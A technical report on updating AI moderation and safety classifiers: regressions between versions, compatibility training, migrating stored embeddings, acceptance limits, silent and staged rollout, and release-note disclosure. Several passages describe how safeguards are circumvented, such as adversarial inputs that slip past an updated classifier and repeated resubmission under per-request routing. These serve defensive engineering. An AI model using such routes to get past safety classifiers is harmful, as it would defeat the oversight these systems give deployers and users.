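| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | −41% |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 74.9% | 74.8% | 79.3% | −34% |
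| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | −29% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, HellaSwag | 32.4% | 69.8% | 69.9% | −5% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, PIQA | 59.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% | −1% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | −2% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | +8% |

MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. When Phi 1.5 replaced the much weaker Phi 1, MUSCLE removed only 1% to 5% of the negative flips, and it lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 3 points. Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of those problems, so it provided few correct answers to learn from. But the accuracy gap doesn't fully explain the results, since MUSCLE cut negative flips by 29% in an update with an 18-point gap and increased them in one with an 8-point gap.

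The 41% also overstates how much more compatible the Llama update became. MUSCLE raised accuracy by 6.6 points, and a model that makes fewer errors tends to have fewer flips. The relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell from 52% to 41%, about a fifth. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the accuracy gain came from combining what the two models knew. A provider shouldn't count on a similar gain in a safety classifier.

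Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change a model's vocabulary of tokens, such as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Meta made that change between its first two versions of Llama Guard, so the method has not been shown to work for that update. They also warn that the new model could inherit the old one's biases. For instance, if an old toxicity classifier wrongly flagged a dialect, a new one trained to imitate it could repeat those errors.

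### When accuracy rises and resistance to attack falls

A safety classifier also needs robustness, the ability to withstand inputs that people alter to get past it. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) looked for regressions in robustness. They took seven image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to a picture, and treated pairs of them as the old and new versions of a model.

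An image counted as a robustness regression if an automated search found a successful alteration against the new model but not against the old one. Even when the new model was more resistant on average, 2% to 6% of the images regressed. The search has to start from scratch for each version, because only replaying attacks collected against the old classifier will miss alterations that work only on the new one.

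Angioni and colleagues then compared positive-congruent training with simply switching to the new model on ten of these updates. On ordinary images, positive-congruent training lowered the error rate by 4.6 points and the NFR by 1.6 points on average. But the share of images that the search could get the model to misclassify rose by 15 points. In the worst case, it rose from 41% to 84% in a model that would have been approved if only accuracy and negative flips had been checked.

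This was probably partly because the training used only unaltered images, so the models lost some of what they had learned from attacks. Adding altered images reduced the average loss of robustness to 4.4 points. Angioni and colleagues' method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, reduced it to 0.3 points. It also trains on altered images, but it imitates the new, more resistant model on every image and the old model only on images where the old one withstood the attack. The NFR still fell by 1.0 point, and robustness regressions fell by 0.2 points.

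These figures don't apply to moderation systems, because the image attacks could change each pixel only slightly, while someone attacking a moderation system can rewrite a whole message. But a provider that fine-tunes a classifier on ordinary traffic to reduce flips could make it more vulnerable to attack in the same way, so it should repeat its attack tests after any compatibility training.

### Stored embeddings and banned examples

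The methods so far preserve decisions, but probes and banks of banned examples depend on the embeddings themselves. A service with such a bank stores the embeddings of known abusive images or texts and flags any upload whose embedding is close enough to one of them.

A new embedding model can make a bank of stored embeddings useless, because two models trained separately place the same image in unrelated positions. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured this with face search in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*. They trained an old model on half the celebrities in a dataset and a new one on all of them. When they searched the old model's embeddings using the new model, accuracy was 0.0%.

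The obvious remedy is to run the new model on every stored item, which engineers call backfilling. Shen and colleagues wanted to avoid this cost, so they trained the new model to produce embeddings that work with the old ones. In the strict sense, a new model is backward compatible if it meets two conditions for every pair of items i and j, where d is the distance between embeddings:

d(new(i), old(j)) ≤ d(old(i), old(j)) if i and j belong to the same class

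d(new(i), old(j)) ≥ d(old(i), old(j)) if they belong to different classes

Nobody can check every pair in a large database, so Shen and colleagues used a weaker criterion. They counted the new model as compatible if searching the old database with new embeddings was more accurate than searching it with old ones.

Their training method uses the old model's final layer, which turns embeddings into classes. The loss is

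L(new final layer, new embeddings) + λ × L(old final layer, new embeddings)

Training adjusts the embeddings and the new final layer but leaves the old final layer fixed. The new embeddings must therefore also work with the old layer. Simply penalising the distance between each item's old and new embeddings failed, with an accuracy of 0.5%.

The next table shows the results for face search. Accuracy is the share of known people the search identified when 1% of searches for strangers produced a false match.

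| Model for the search | Model for the database | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
| New, compatible training | Old | 67.2% |
| New, compatible training | New, compatible training | 73.9% |
| New, ordinary training | New, ordinary training | 76.9% |

The compatible model improved the search without any backfilling, but it captured less than half of the possible gain. Even after a full backfill, it scored 3 points below the model with ordinary training. A variant that made better use of the new training data narrowed the gap to 2.5 points. Compatibility failed altogether in two cases, once when the new model used a very different training loss and once when its embeddings could no longer contain negative numbers.

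These accuracies assume a suitable threshold for each pair of models. A new model can pass the compatibility test and still have a different false-positive rate at the old matching threshold, so a deployer with a bank of banned examples should check that threshold on harmless uploads.

The same loss could in principle keep existing probes working. A linear probe is a final layer that takes embeddings as input, so a provider could include each existing probe in the training of a new backbone. This would remove the need for realignment, but it's hard to recommend. It would constrain a large model to preserve a small one that the provider can retrain with little compute, and Duan found that retraining usually restores a probe's ranking. The backbone would also be trained partly on the probe's outputs, which could make the probe less useful as an independent check.

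### Moving old embeddings forward

Making a new model backward compatible can noticeably reduce its accuracy when the old model learned much less. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021) trained an old model on 500 of ImageNet's classes and a new one on all 1,000. Backward-compatible training cut the new model's own search accuracy from 68.1% to 62.4%. Using the new model to search the old database gave 46.9%, hardly better than the old model's 46.5%. A safety provider could face the same problem if it adds categories of harm that the old model never learned to distinguish.

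Ramanujan and colleagues left the new model alone and converted the stored embeddings instead. They trained a small network h to turn an old embedding into an approximation of the new one:

h(old embedding, side-information) ≈ new embedding

An old embedding may lack details that the new model needs, such as shape if the old model only had to recognise colours. The side-information is a second embedding that the service stores with each item from the start, in case a later model needs details missing from the first. The best side-information came from a model trained without labels, which is less likely to discard details because it isn't trained for a particular task.

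Searching the converted database with the new model gave an accuracy of 65.0%, and the new model's own accuracy stayed at 68.1%. Without side-information, search accuracy was 61.8%, still far above the 46.9% from backward-compatible training, so a service that never stored side-information can still gain a lot from conversion. Conversion also doesn't need the original images, which helps if the service has deleted them or received only embeddings from a partner.

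Converting old embeddings to new ones suits banks of examples better than probes. Ramanujan and colleagues note that any model trained on the old embeddings still has to change after the conversion, while a search for the nearest stored item doesn't. Realignment instead maps new embeddings to old ones.

A service can also combine conversion with backfilling. *FastFill* (Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues, 2023) converts all the stored embeddings first, then gradually recomputes them from the original items, starting with those whose conversion seems least certain. This improves search faster than recomputing them in random order. A safety team might prefer to start with the most dangerous examples, even if their conversions look reliable.

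### Half-migrated databases

During a gradual backfill, some stored embeddings come from the old model and some from the new one. The two models' similarity scores may not be on the same scale, even if each ranks its own items well. *PoTAS* (Byun, Chang and Moon, November 2026) describes an update of a model that matches images with text, in which the new model's best score was higher than the old model's for every query. A search that merged the two models' results by raw score therefore always chose an item that the service had already moved to the new model, whether or not it was relevant. Accuracy dropped as soon as the migration began, and on average it stayed below the old model's until at least 70% of the database had moved.

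PoTAS puts the new scores on the old scale with a straight-line conversion, a × score + b. It looks only at the highest scores for each query, since these decide which item comes first:

a = (standard deviation of the top old scores) / (standard deviation of the top new scores)

b = (mean of the top old scores) − a × (mean of the top new scores)

Suppose the top old scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the top new scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Then a is 0.5 and b is 0, so a new score of 0.66 becomes 0.33, which is higher than an old score of 0.32.

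PoTAS takes top scores from each part of the database in proportion to its size. With 20 in total and a tenth of the database moved, it takes 2 from the new part and 18 from the old. Taking 10 from each would reach much further down the small part's ranking and distort the comparison. PoTAS also adjusts b partly to each query. A short extra training step refines the network that converts new queries for use with old embeddings.

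Byun and colleagues tested four updates on three sets of captioned images. Averaged over the whole migration, plain merging ranked the correct item first in 56% to 62% of searches, depending on the conversion network, and PoTAS did so in 72% to 73%. Most of the gain came from adjusting the scores, which needed no training. On average, PoTAS was the only method they tested that beat the old model from the start of the migration.

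A search engine always picks a best result, while most uploads to a moderated service match nothing in the bank. PoTAS makes the two sets of scores comparable, but it doesn't control how often harmless uploads exceed a threshold. Because a moderation team doesn't need a single ranking, it can take the simpler approach of setting a separate threshold for each part of the bank and flagging any upload that exceeds either one. If each part wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless uploads, the combined false-positive rate is at most 1%. The team would have to reset both thresholds as the migration proceeds, since a part with more examples produces more accidental matches.

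### When compatibility is worth its cost

A provider should work to keep versions compatible mainly when it can't rebuild whatever depends on the old one. Probes and banks of examples are usually easy to rebuild. At 500 images a second, recomputing a bank of a million examples takes about 33 minutes, so there is little reason to accept a weaker model for years to avoid it. A billion examples would take 23 days at the same speed. In that case, or if the originals are gone, converting the old embeddings is a better first choice than backward-compatible training because it doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy. For a probe, the provider should first try retraining it and setting a new threshold.

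People's reliance on particular decisions is harder to rebuild. Before trying to preserve those decisions, the provider should find out how many of the flips come from randomness in retraining. If most do, averaging several copies is safer because it doesn't teach the new version the old one's mistakes. Focal distillation makes more sense if many flips remain, both versions follow the same policy, and they are about equally good.

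The provider can then train one version with the penalty and one without, on the same data, and compare them on separate harmful items. If the penalty preserves 30 of the old version's detections but prevents 35 new ones, the provider might accept it for a category in which moderators depend on the classifier. If it prevents 130 new ones, as it would at the rate in the last row of the first table, the provider should release the version trained without it and warn deployers about the 30 lost detections.

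If the policy has changed, the provider has to use the new labels to decide which old answers were right. Otherwise, the extra weight will preserve decisions that the new policy was meant to end. Even with new labels, the basic weight α pulls the new version's output on every example towards the old version's. A cautious provider would therefore remove the penalty for examples whose labels have changed and for new attacks that the old version missed. No published result shows how well focal distillation works with these exceptions, so the provider would have to test it.

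When only a few lost detections matter, the provider can add labelled examples of them to the training data without constraining the model's other predictions. The provider should keep some similar examples out of training and use them for testing, because a model can memorise its training examples and still miss new threats of the same kind.

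## Deciding whether to release, and switching over

Compatibility training rarely removes every regression, so the provider has to decide whether the remaining ones are acceptable, and each deployer has to decide the same for its own product. Both should write down their limits before they see any results, because someone who already knows that the new version no longer catches 6% of threats can easily talk themselves into accepting that.

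### Acceptance limits

Newly missed harm and newly blocked harmless items need separate limits, just as they need separate figures, and severe categories need stricter ones. A forum might choose these:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Newly missed harm, most categories | 8% of what the old version caught |
| Newly missed child exploitation and violent threats | 1% of what the old version caught |
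| Newly blocked harmless items | 0.5% of what the old version passed |
| Recall, compared with a fixed reference version | 2 points lower |
| False-positive rate, compared with the same reference | 0.5 points higher |

The forum can set its limits by deciding how many new errors a day it would accept. If the old version catches 200 threats and passes 100,000 harmless posts a day, the limits of 1% and 0.5% allow up to 2 newly missed threats and 500 newly blocked harmless posts a day. The new version in the 10,000-item example would fail both limits, since it newly misses 11% of the harmful items and newly blocks 1.4% of the harmless ones.

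Retraining alone causes some flips, so a provider that sets every limit at 1% may never be able to release an update. For the severe categories, it may have to keep the old version running beside the new one.

### The rule of three

If the new version catches all 300 test threats that the old version caught, the true rate of newly missed threats could still be about 1%. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 300 items, the upper 95% limit is therefore about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the items are a random sample of the threats the classifier will receive, so it doesn't apply to a set of cases saved because they were memorable.

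If the test does find misses, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n for one miss, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. The tester should compare this upper limit, not the observed rate, with the acceptance limit. With 300 items and an acceptance limit of 1%, a single miss is enough for the classifier to fail, because the true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

Small tests are also more likely to reject good versions. A version that newly misses only 0.2% of threats would have a 55% chance of completing 300 items without a new miss. With 775 items, the tester could allow three new misses under the same 1% limit, and this version would pass about 93% of the time.

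### How small losses add up

If each release is allowed to lose 1 point of recall, five releases can lower recall from 80% to 75% even though each one passes. Testing each release against the previous one also makes the decline hard to detect. If the new version catches an additional 5% of harmful items that the old one missed, a tester needs about 6,800 harmful items for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point fall. Under the same assumption, testing against the first version takes about 370 harmful items to have the same chance of detecting the 5-point fall.

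Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the standard can fall over a series of trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for medical software. It counted an update as acceptable if neither recall nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved.

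In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.

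| Approval rule | Updates approved, steady decline | Final recall, steady decline | Final recall, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates with the last approved version allowed recall to fall by about 7 points in the simulation of steady decline. Comparing them only with the first version prevented that loss but worked badly in the second simulation. The first version had become an easy standard to meet, so the rule approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier gains.

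A provider should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed reference version and with the best version since. The rule in the last row does this by testing against the oldest approved version first and stopping at the first failure. It also divides a fixed error allowance among the tests, so that the expected number of bad approvals is at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. This caution delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer whose every proposal was a large improvement, recall averaged 75% over the run under this rule, compared with 77% when candidates were compared with the last version.

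The guarantee depends on stable data, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) gives the same warning about such procedures. When the simulated models took turns being the better one, the strict rule averaged 69% recall, compared with 71% for never updating. Moderation traffic changes, so a provider should keep the reference version usable and run it on recent items instead of relying on its old results. A deployer can't do this once the provider retires that version, but it can save the version's verdicts on a fixed test set beforehand.

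### What a 300-item acceptance test missed

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies an acceptance test to updates of a moderation system. The system adds two probes to an unmodified Llama Guard 3. Both read the model's embeddings, one for items the model labels safe and the other for items it labels unsafe. If a probe estimates that a label probably conflicts with the deployer's policy, the system reverses the label. The updates tested changed the probes, not Llama Guard.

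In 100 simulated attack campaigns, Sandoval and Topcu mixed a growing share of an unfamiliar kind of harm into recorded traffic. When their monitor raised an alarm, they refitted the probes using 300 items labelled by a language model and tested them on 300 other labelled items. An update passed if, compared with before the campaign, recall had fallen by no more than 5 points and the false-positive rate had risen by no more than 5 points. After a failure they added labels and tried again, up to four times in all.

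Updates passed in 79 of the campaigns. The updated probes had higher recall than the ones they replaced in 44 cases, the same recall in 27 and lower recall in 8. The median change in recall was a gain of 1.4 points, and changes ranged from a loss of 4.1 to a gain of 9.8. The false-positive rate rose in 25 cases, each time by less than one point.

An update that lowered recall could pass because the test compared it with the level before the campaign rather than with the probes already in use. Requiring updates to beat those probes as well would have blocked the eight that lowered recall, but those falls may have been due to chance. One of the 300-item test sets contained only 47 harmful items, so a 4-point fall there is about two items.

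The small test sets are the more serious weakness. Sandoval and Topcu put the standard error of each recall figure at 3 to 7 points. With a standard error of 5 points, an update whose true recall was 10 points below the old level would still pass about one time in six, and an update that exactly matched the old level would fail equally often. If a provider tested four updates that were 10 points worse, each on a separate sample, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would pass.

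Some of the actual decisions depended on which items were drawn. In a rerun with different items and no cap on labels, 11 of the 21 rejected campaigns passed, five of them with no more labels than the original cap allowed, and three of the 79 accepted campaigns failed. Sandoval and Topcu also retested one failed system with refitted probes. It failed again on 300 items but passed on 2,820.

The separate limit on false positives proved useful. When Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard itself after one failed campaign, its recall rose by about 6 points, and all five training runs would have passed a test of recall alone. But in four of them, the model blocked too many harmless items.

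They also ran several campaigns in a row on the same system, with each accepted result becoming the standard for the next update. The same kind of moving reference caused bio-creep in the simulations. The longest run had four accepted repairs, so a tolerance of 5 points for each could in principle have allowed a total fall of 20 points.

### Running the new version silently

A version that passes on labelled items can still behave unexpectedly on live traffic. The deployer should first run it silently, with both versions scoring every item but only the old version's verdict taking effect. A week is a sensible minimum, because weekend traffic often differs from weekday traffic. Besides verdicts, the deployer can check response times, errors and missing category names.

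Moderators then review the disagreements without knowing which version flagged each item. Suppose the versions disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 items a day, with 500 flagged only by the old version. Moderators read 150 of these 500 and find 45 harmful, so the new version would miss roughly 150 harmful items a day that the old one catches. If the old version catches 3,000 a day, the loss is about 5%, plus or minus about one percentage point, which is within the forum's general limit of 8%. In severe categories, moderators should read every disagreement.

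Silent running misses some problems. Because the new version doesn't block anything yet, nobody tries to get around it or complains about what it would wrongly block. A classifier that checks replies also has no reply to score when the old version blocks the prompt.

### Moving traffic in stages

The next step is to let the new version decide for a growing share of traffic, for example 1%, then 10%, then 50%. The deployer should assign whole accounts to a version, not single requests. If a random 10% of requests went to the new version, someone whose text only the old version blocks could keep resubmitting it and would have a 90% chance of getting through within 22 tries.

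The first stage is good for finding crashes and mass blocking but poor for finding rare harm. Suppose the new version makes a serious miss once in 10,000 items, and the service handles 100,000 items a day. A first stage covering 1% of traffic would include one such miss every ten days. Silent running on all the traffic would include ten a day, so it makes little sense to skip silent running and rely on a cautious first stage.

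After the last stage, the deployer should swap the two versions' roles and keep the old one, which must be pinned, running silently for an overlap period. Moderators still review items that only the old version flags, so they can find harm that the new version misses. The overlap should last at least as long as the slowest check that depends on the classifier, such as a monthly report, plus time to fix whatever that check finds.

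### When to roll back

The deployer should choose the triggers for a rollback before the switch, and name someone who can order it at night. The forum might use these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| 6 newly missed threats in a day | Old version decides on threats again |
| More than 0.5% of harmless items newly blocked | Return to the previous stage |
| Urgent review queue longer than 4 hours | Return to the previous stage |
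| More than 0.1% of requests get no verdict | Full rollback |

The forum decided to accept only 2 threats a day, but the first trigger is set at 6 because daily counts vary by chance. If the true average is 2, a trigger of 6 would go off on about 1.7% of days, compared with about one day in three for a trigger of 3.

Flag counts are most fairly compared between accounts on the two versions on the same day, since a comparison with last week would mix the effects of the update with those of the news. The deployer should also keep a baseline from before the switch. After Sandoval and Topcu updated a monitor's baseline of normal traffic to include earlier attacks, it never raised an alarm in two of their repeated campaigns.

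A rollback has to restore the old threshold, category names and prompt template along with the old version. For a probe, it has to restore the old backbone too. Rolling back also reopens every gap the new version had closed, which is a good reason to roll back only the category that caused the problem.

### Letting both versions decide

During the overlap, the deployer can also combine the two verdicts. In the 10,000-item example, this gives:

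| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version alone | 80% | 2.0% | 82% | 980 |
| Flag if either version flags | 89% | 3.3% | 75% | 1,190 |
| Flag only if both flag | 71% | 0.7% | 92% | 770 |

Flagging content when either version flags it still catches everything the old version caught, so this rule suits the severe categories. Requiring both versions to flag it suits a service whose main problem is wrongful blocks.

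A deployer could get part of the same effect from one version by moving its threshold. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless items, a single version with a 3.3% false-positive rate would have a recall of about 86%, compared with 89% for the pair. At a 0.7% false-positive rate, recall would be about 66% for the single version and 71% for the pair. The pair does better because the versions make partly different mistakes, but the deployer has to run both classifiers to gain those three to five or so percentage points.

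A third option is to block an item if both versions flag it and send it to a moderator if only one does. Moderators would read 420 of the 10,000 items, which would take seven hours at a minute each. If they judged all of them correctly, recall would be 89% and the false-positive rate 0.7%. On live traffic, where harm is rarer, a smaller share of the items they read would be harmful.

All of these arrangements end when the provider retires the old version. Before then, the deployer should ask the provider to fix the regressions that matter most.

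### Change plans for medical devices

Providers and deployers could agree on limits and procedures once, instead of negotiating every release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system like this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the FDA reviews a set of planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without another review.

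The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA asked manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Feng and colleagues' simulations support a similar approach. The impact assessment also has to cover the combined effect of all the changes.

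If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't introduce the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause lay outside the plan. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also explain how it will keep developers from learning too much about test data they reuse, how users will see which version produced a result, and whether users can opt out of an update.

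A contract for a safety classifier could follow the same outline. It might let the provider retrain on new attacks under the same policy, as long as the new version meets the agreed limits and the old one stays available for 90 days. A new taxonomy or score scale would need the deployer's approval. The comparison is imperfect because no regulator would enforce such a contract and a provider can't list next month's attacks in advance.

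Few manufacturers use the plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, and about a quarter of those plans did not describe how users would learn of changes. Other countries may adopt the idea, as an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

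### Same-day fixes

When attackers are already using a gap, more attacks get through while a fix is being tested. Suppose they use it 50 times a day and the full procedure takes two weeks. Waiting lets 700 attacks through. If a quick fix wrongly blocks 0.1% of 100,000 harmless requests a day, releasing it now means 1,400 wrongful blocks over the same two weeks. Most deployers would accept that if the gap exposed instructions for making a weapon, but they could wait if it only let through a new spelling of a mild insult.

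The safest quick fix is a small extra classifier or rule that runs beside the current version and can only add flags. It can't make the system miss harm that it caught before, so the urgent checks are mostly for wrongful blocks. Replacing the whole classifier in a day is much riskier, because any category could get worse.

Four checks should still come before release, and a prepared team can do them in a few hours:

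1. Test the fix on the reported attack and on reworded versions of it.
2. Run the saved examples of severe harm through the complete system, in case the fix breaks something else.
3. Score at least 3,000 recent harmless items. If the fix blocks none of them, the rule of three puts its false-positive rate below about 0.1%.
4. Switch the fix off and on again, to make sure that a rollback works.

The team can wait until after release to break down the results by language and category, relabel flips blind and compare the fix with the reference version. It can also set the threshold more precisely then, if the initial setting errs towards blocking too much. The fix can't run silently before release, but the team can log everything that only the fix flags and review a sample the same evening.

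The fix should also have an expiry date, for example 14 days after release, by which it must either pass the full test or be removed. Anthropic had weeks to prepare its new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5, and it still flagged harmless coding requests more often, so a fix written in an afternoon will probably block too much as well. Without a deadline, the team may never correct it.

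## What a release note should report

When a provider releases an update, it has both versions of the classifier, a labelled test set and a list of the changes it meant to make. Deployers need much of this information to apply the limits and plan the switch described above, and they get it only if the provider shares it. Some providers now publish parts of it, but none of the documents below covers all of it, so the minimum report proposed later in this section combines existing practices with new ones.

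### What providers publish now

OpenAI published its information sheet on omni-moderation in June 2026, 20 months after it released the model and seven months after it shut down the old one. The sheet gives one test result for each category of harm, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To calculate it, a tester lowers the threshold step by step, records precision P and recall R at each step, and averages the precision over all levels of recall:

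AUPRC ≈ Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

The AUPRC results run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A classifier that scored items at random would have an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful items in the test set. A result of 0.637 would therefore be good if 5% of the items were threatening harassment and poor if 60% were, but the sheet doesn't give the share.

Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether an old threshold still works. The sheet gives no recommended thresholds. Its results cover text only, although the model also checks images in six categories. The only comparison with the previous model is a sentence about better accuracy in forty languages, and the sheet doesn't report how many decisions changed.

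OpenAI disclosed far more in November 2026 about a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) has separate sections on how OpenAI selected the launch version, how early partners tested it, and its known limitations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any classifier of this kind. ROOST, which makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its description is specific. The card reports results for photographs and for AI-generated images, lists video as untested, and reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. It also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic.

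In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight the classifier's results by race. Its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. An average over all images would have hidden this gap. But the figures cover only one version, so they don't show whether the gap is wider or narrower than with OpenAI's previous tool.

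OpenAI compared the two tools' overall results. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

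This is a large improvement for reviewers, who would look at about half as many images. But "roughly the same number" doesn't show how many images the two classifiers labeled differently, so the new classifier may have missed some abusive images that the old one found.

Anthropic's posts about Claude Fable 5 describe safeguard changes in words. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that its new cybersecurity classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often, but gave no rate. A company with a coding product could not tell from the post whether to expect one extra block in 10,000 requests or one in 50.

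The August post about biology reports an 85% fall in requests diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic's only statement about harm the new classifier might miss was that it had checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. If 1,000 diverted requests became 150, most of the 850 no longer diverted were probably harmless, as Anthropic intended, but readers can't estimate from the post how many were not. The post is clearer about policy, listing virology, toxicology and molecular design as subjects that Fable 5 still passes to the weaker model.

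Some changes may reach users without a release note. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in the week of its launch and was moved to a weaker model. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the same classifier may have classified the question differently the second time. If each response had included the classifier's version number, the writer could have told which was more likely.

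Providers are better at announcing dates. OpenAI lists a notice date, a shutdown date and a recommended replacement for each model it retires, and it gave six months' notice for image models shutting down on December 1, 2026. On its *Claude Fable 5* page, Anthropic rules out retiring that model before June 9, 2027, a year after its release. But the commitment covers only the model, not the classifiers around it, which Anthropic changed twice in the first two months.

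Thresholds are rarer, but a small developer has published them in *Qwen3 CSAM Guard 0.6b v1*, the card for an open classifier of text prompts. The card lists a suggested threshold for each variant of the model, along with the recall, the precision and the counts of right and wrong decisions on a test set of 4,633 prompts in 16 languages. That is enough for a deployer to start from, but the card covers only one version, so it doesn't show how to convert a threshold from an older one.

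### Checklists that leave a visible gap

Medical researchers have worked on a similar reporting problem for longer. TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, began in 2015 as a checklist of 22 items. It asks authors who test an existing model to describe any updating they did, such as recalibration, and to report the results. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) extends the guideline to data from several hospitals or studies, where a model may work well in one place and badly in another. The IVF study described earlier printed the original, recalibrated and revised coefficients side by side, which shows how useful such reporting can be. A provider would rarely publish a classifier's weights, but it could print old and new thresholds in the same way.

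Debray and colleagues also object to the word "validation", because it suggests that a model either passes or fails. They write that the purpose of a test is to measure how well the model performs. Anthropic's assurance about its biology classifier has the same weakness, since a reader would want a rate and it reports a pass.

Medical journals can ask authors to submit a completed checklist, so an editor can see which items are missing. Classifier providers have no such editor, but there are other ways to make missing answers visible. Coop, ROOST's free moderation software, shows a model card for every outside classifier that a user connects, even if every field on the card is empty. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a public scorecard for AI developers, gives one point or none for each question and includes a sample answer that would earn the point.

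The index also requires disclosures to use specified units. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, Meta gets no point for disclosing the computing power used in training because it reported hours of processor time instead of the number of operations. By a similar standard, a release note would earn a point for "flags 0.4% of harmless coding requests, up from 0.1%" but not for "flags harmless requests more often." The index covers general AI models, so a version for safety classifiers would need its own questions.

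EU law requires some related disclosures, but neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act expressly requires a provider to warn customers before it changes a safeguard. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. An annual figure can average over several versions of a classifier, and deployers would see it long after a version changed. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, but a small dedicated classifier probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model.

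In June 2026, Anthropic voluntarily promised to let US government partners test its safeguards before major releases and to share the new safeguards it builds after serious jailbreaks. The promise does not extend to customers.

### A minimum report

The table lists nine proposed items for every release note. The middle column gives a failure from the earlier sections that the item would have exposed, and the last column gives the closest practice among the documents described so far.

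| Item | Failure it would have exposed | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, with a version number | Gemini developers couldn't tell whether a filter, the model or a redirect had blocked their apps | OpenAI's change log; Lakera's one-line notes |
| Flips in each direction, by category and language | Llama Guard 4 caught fewer violent threats on Instagram's rules while its average F1 rose | None |
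| Noise floor | Retrained toxicity classifiers disagreed on 7% to 8% of items with no deliberate change | None |
| Recall and false-positive rate at the old threshold | A probe's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% while AUROC hardly moved | None |
| Equivalent new thresholds | A developer's daily flags went from 10 to about 1,000 | Suggested thresholds for a single version |
| Known regressions | Harmless coding requests blocked more often, by an unknown amount | Anthropic's warning, without a rate |
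| Policy changes | Llama Guard's GDPR scores fell although the published privacy definition stayed the same | Anthropic's list of biology subjects still diverted |
| Retirement dates | Google retired a Gemini preview about six weeks after its release | OpenAI's and Anthropic's published dates |
| A way for deployers to test | Researchers found Perspective's change in scores only when they rescored old data | OpenAI's 13 months with both models available |

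The four items on flips, noise and thresholds are therefore mostly proposals. The rest would extend things that at least one provider already does.

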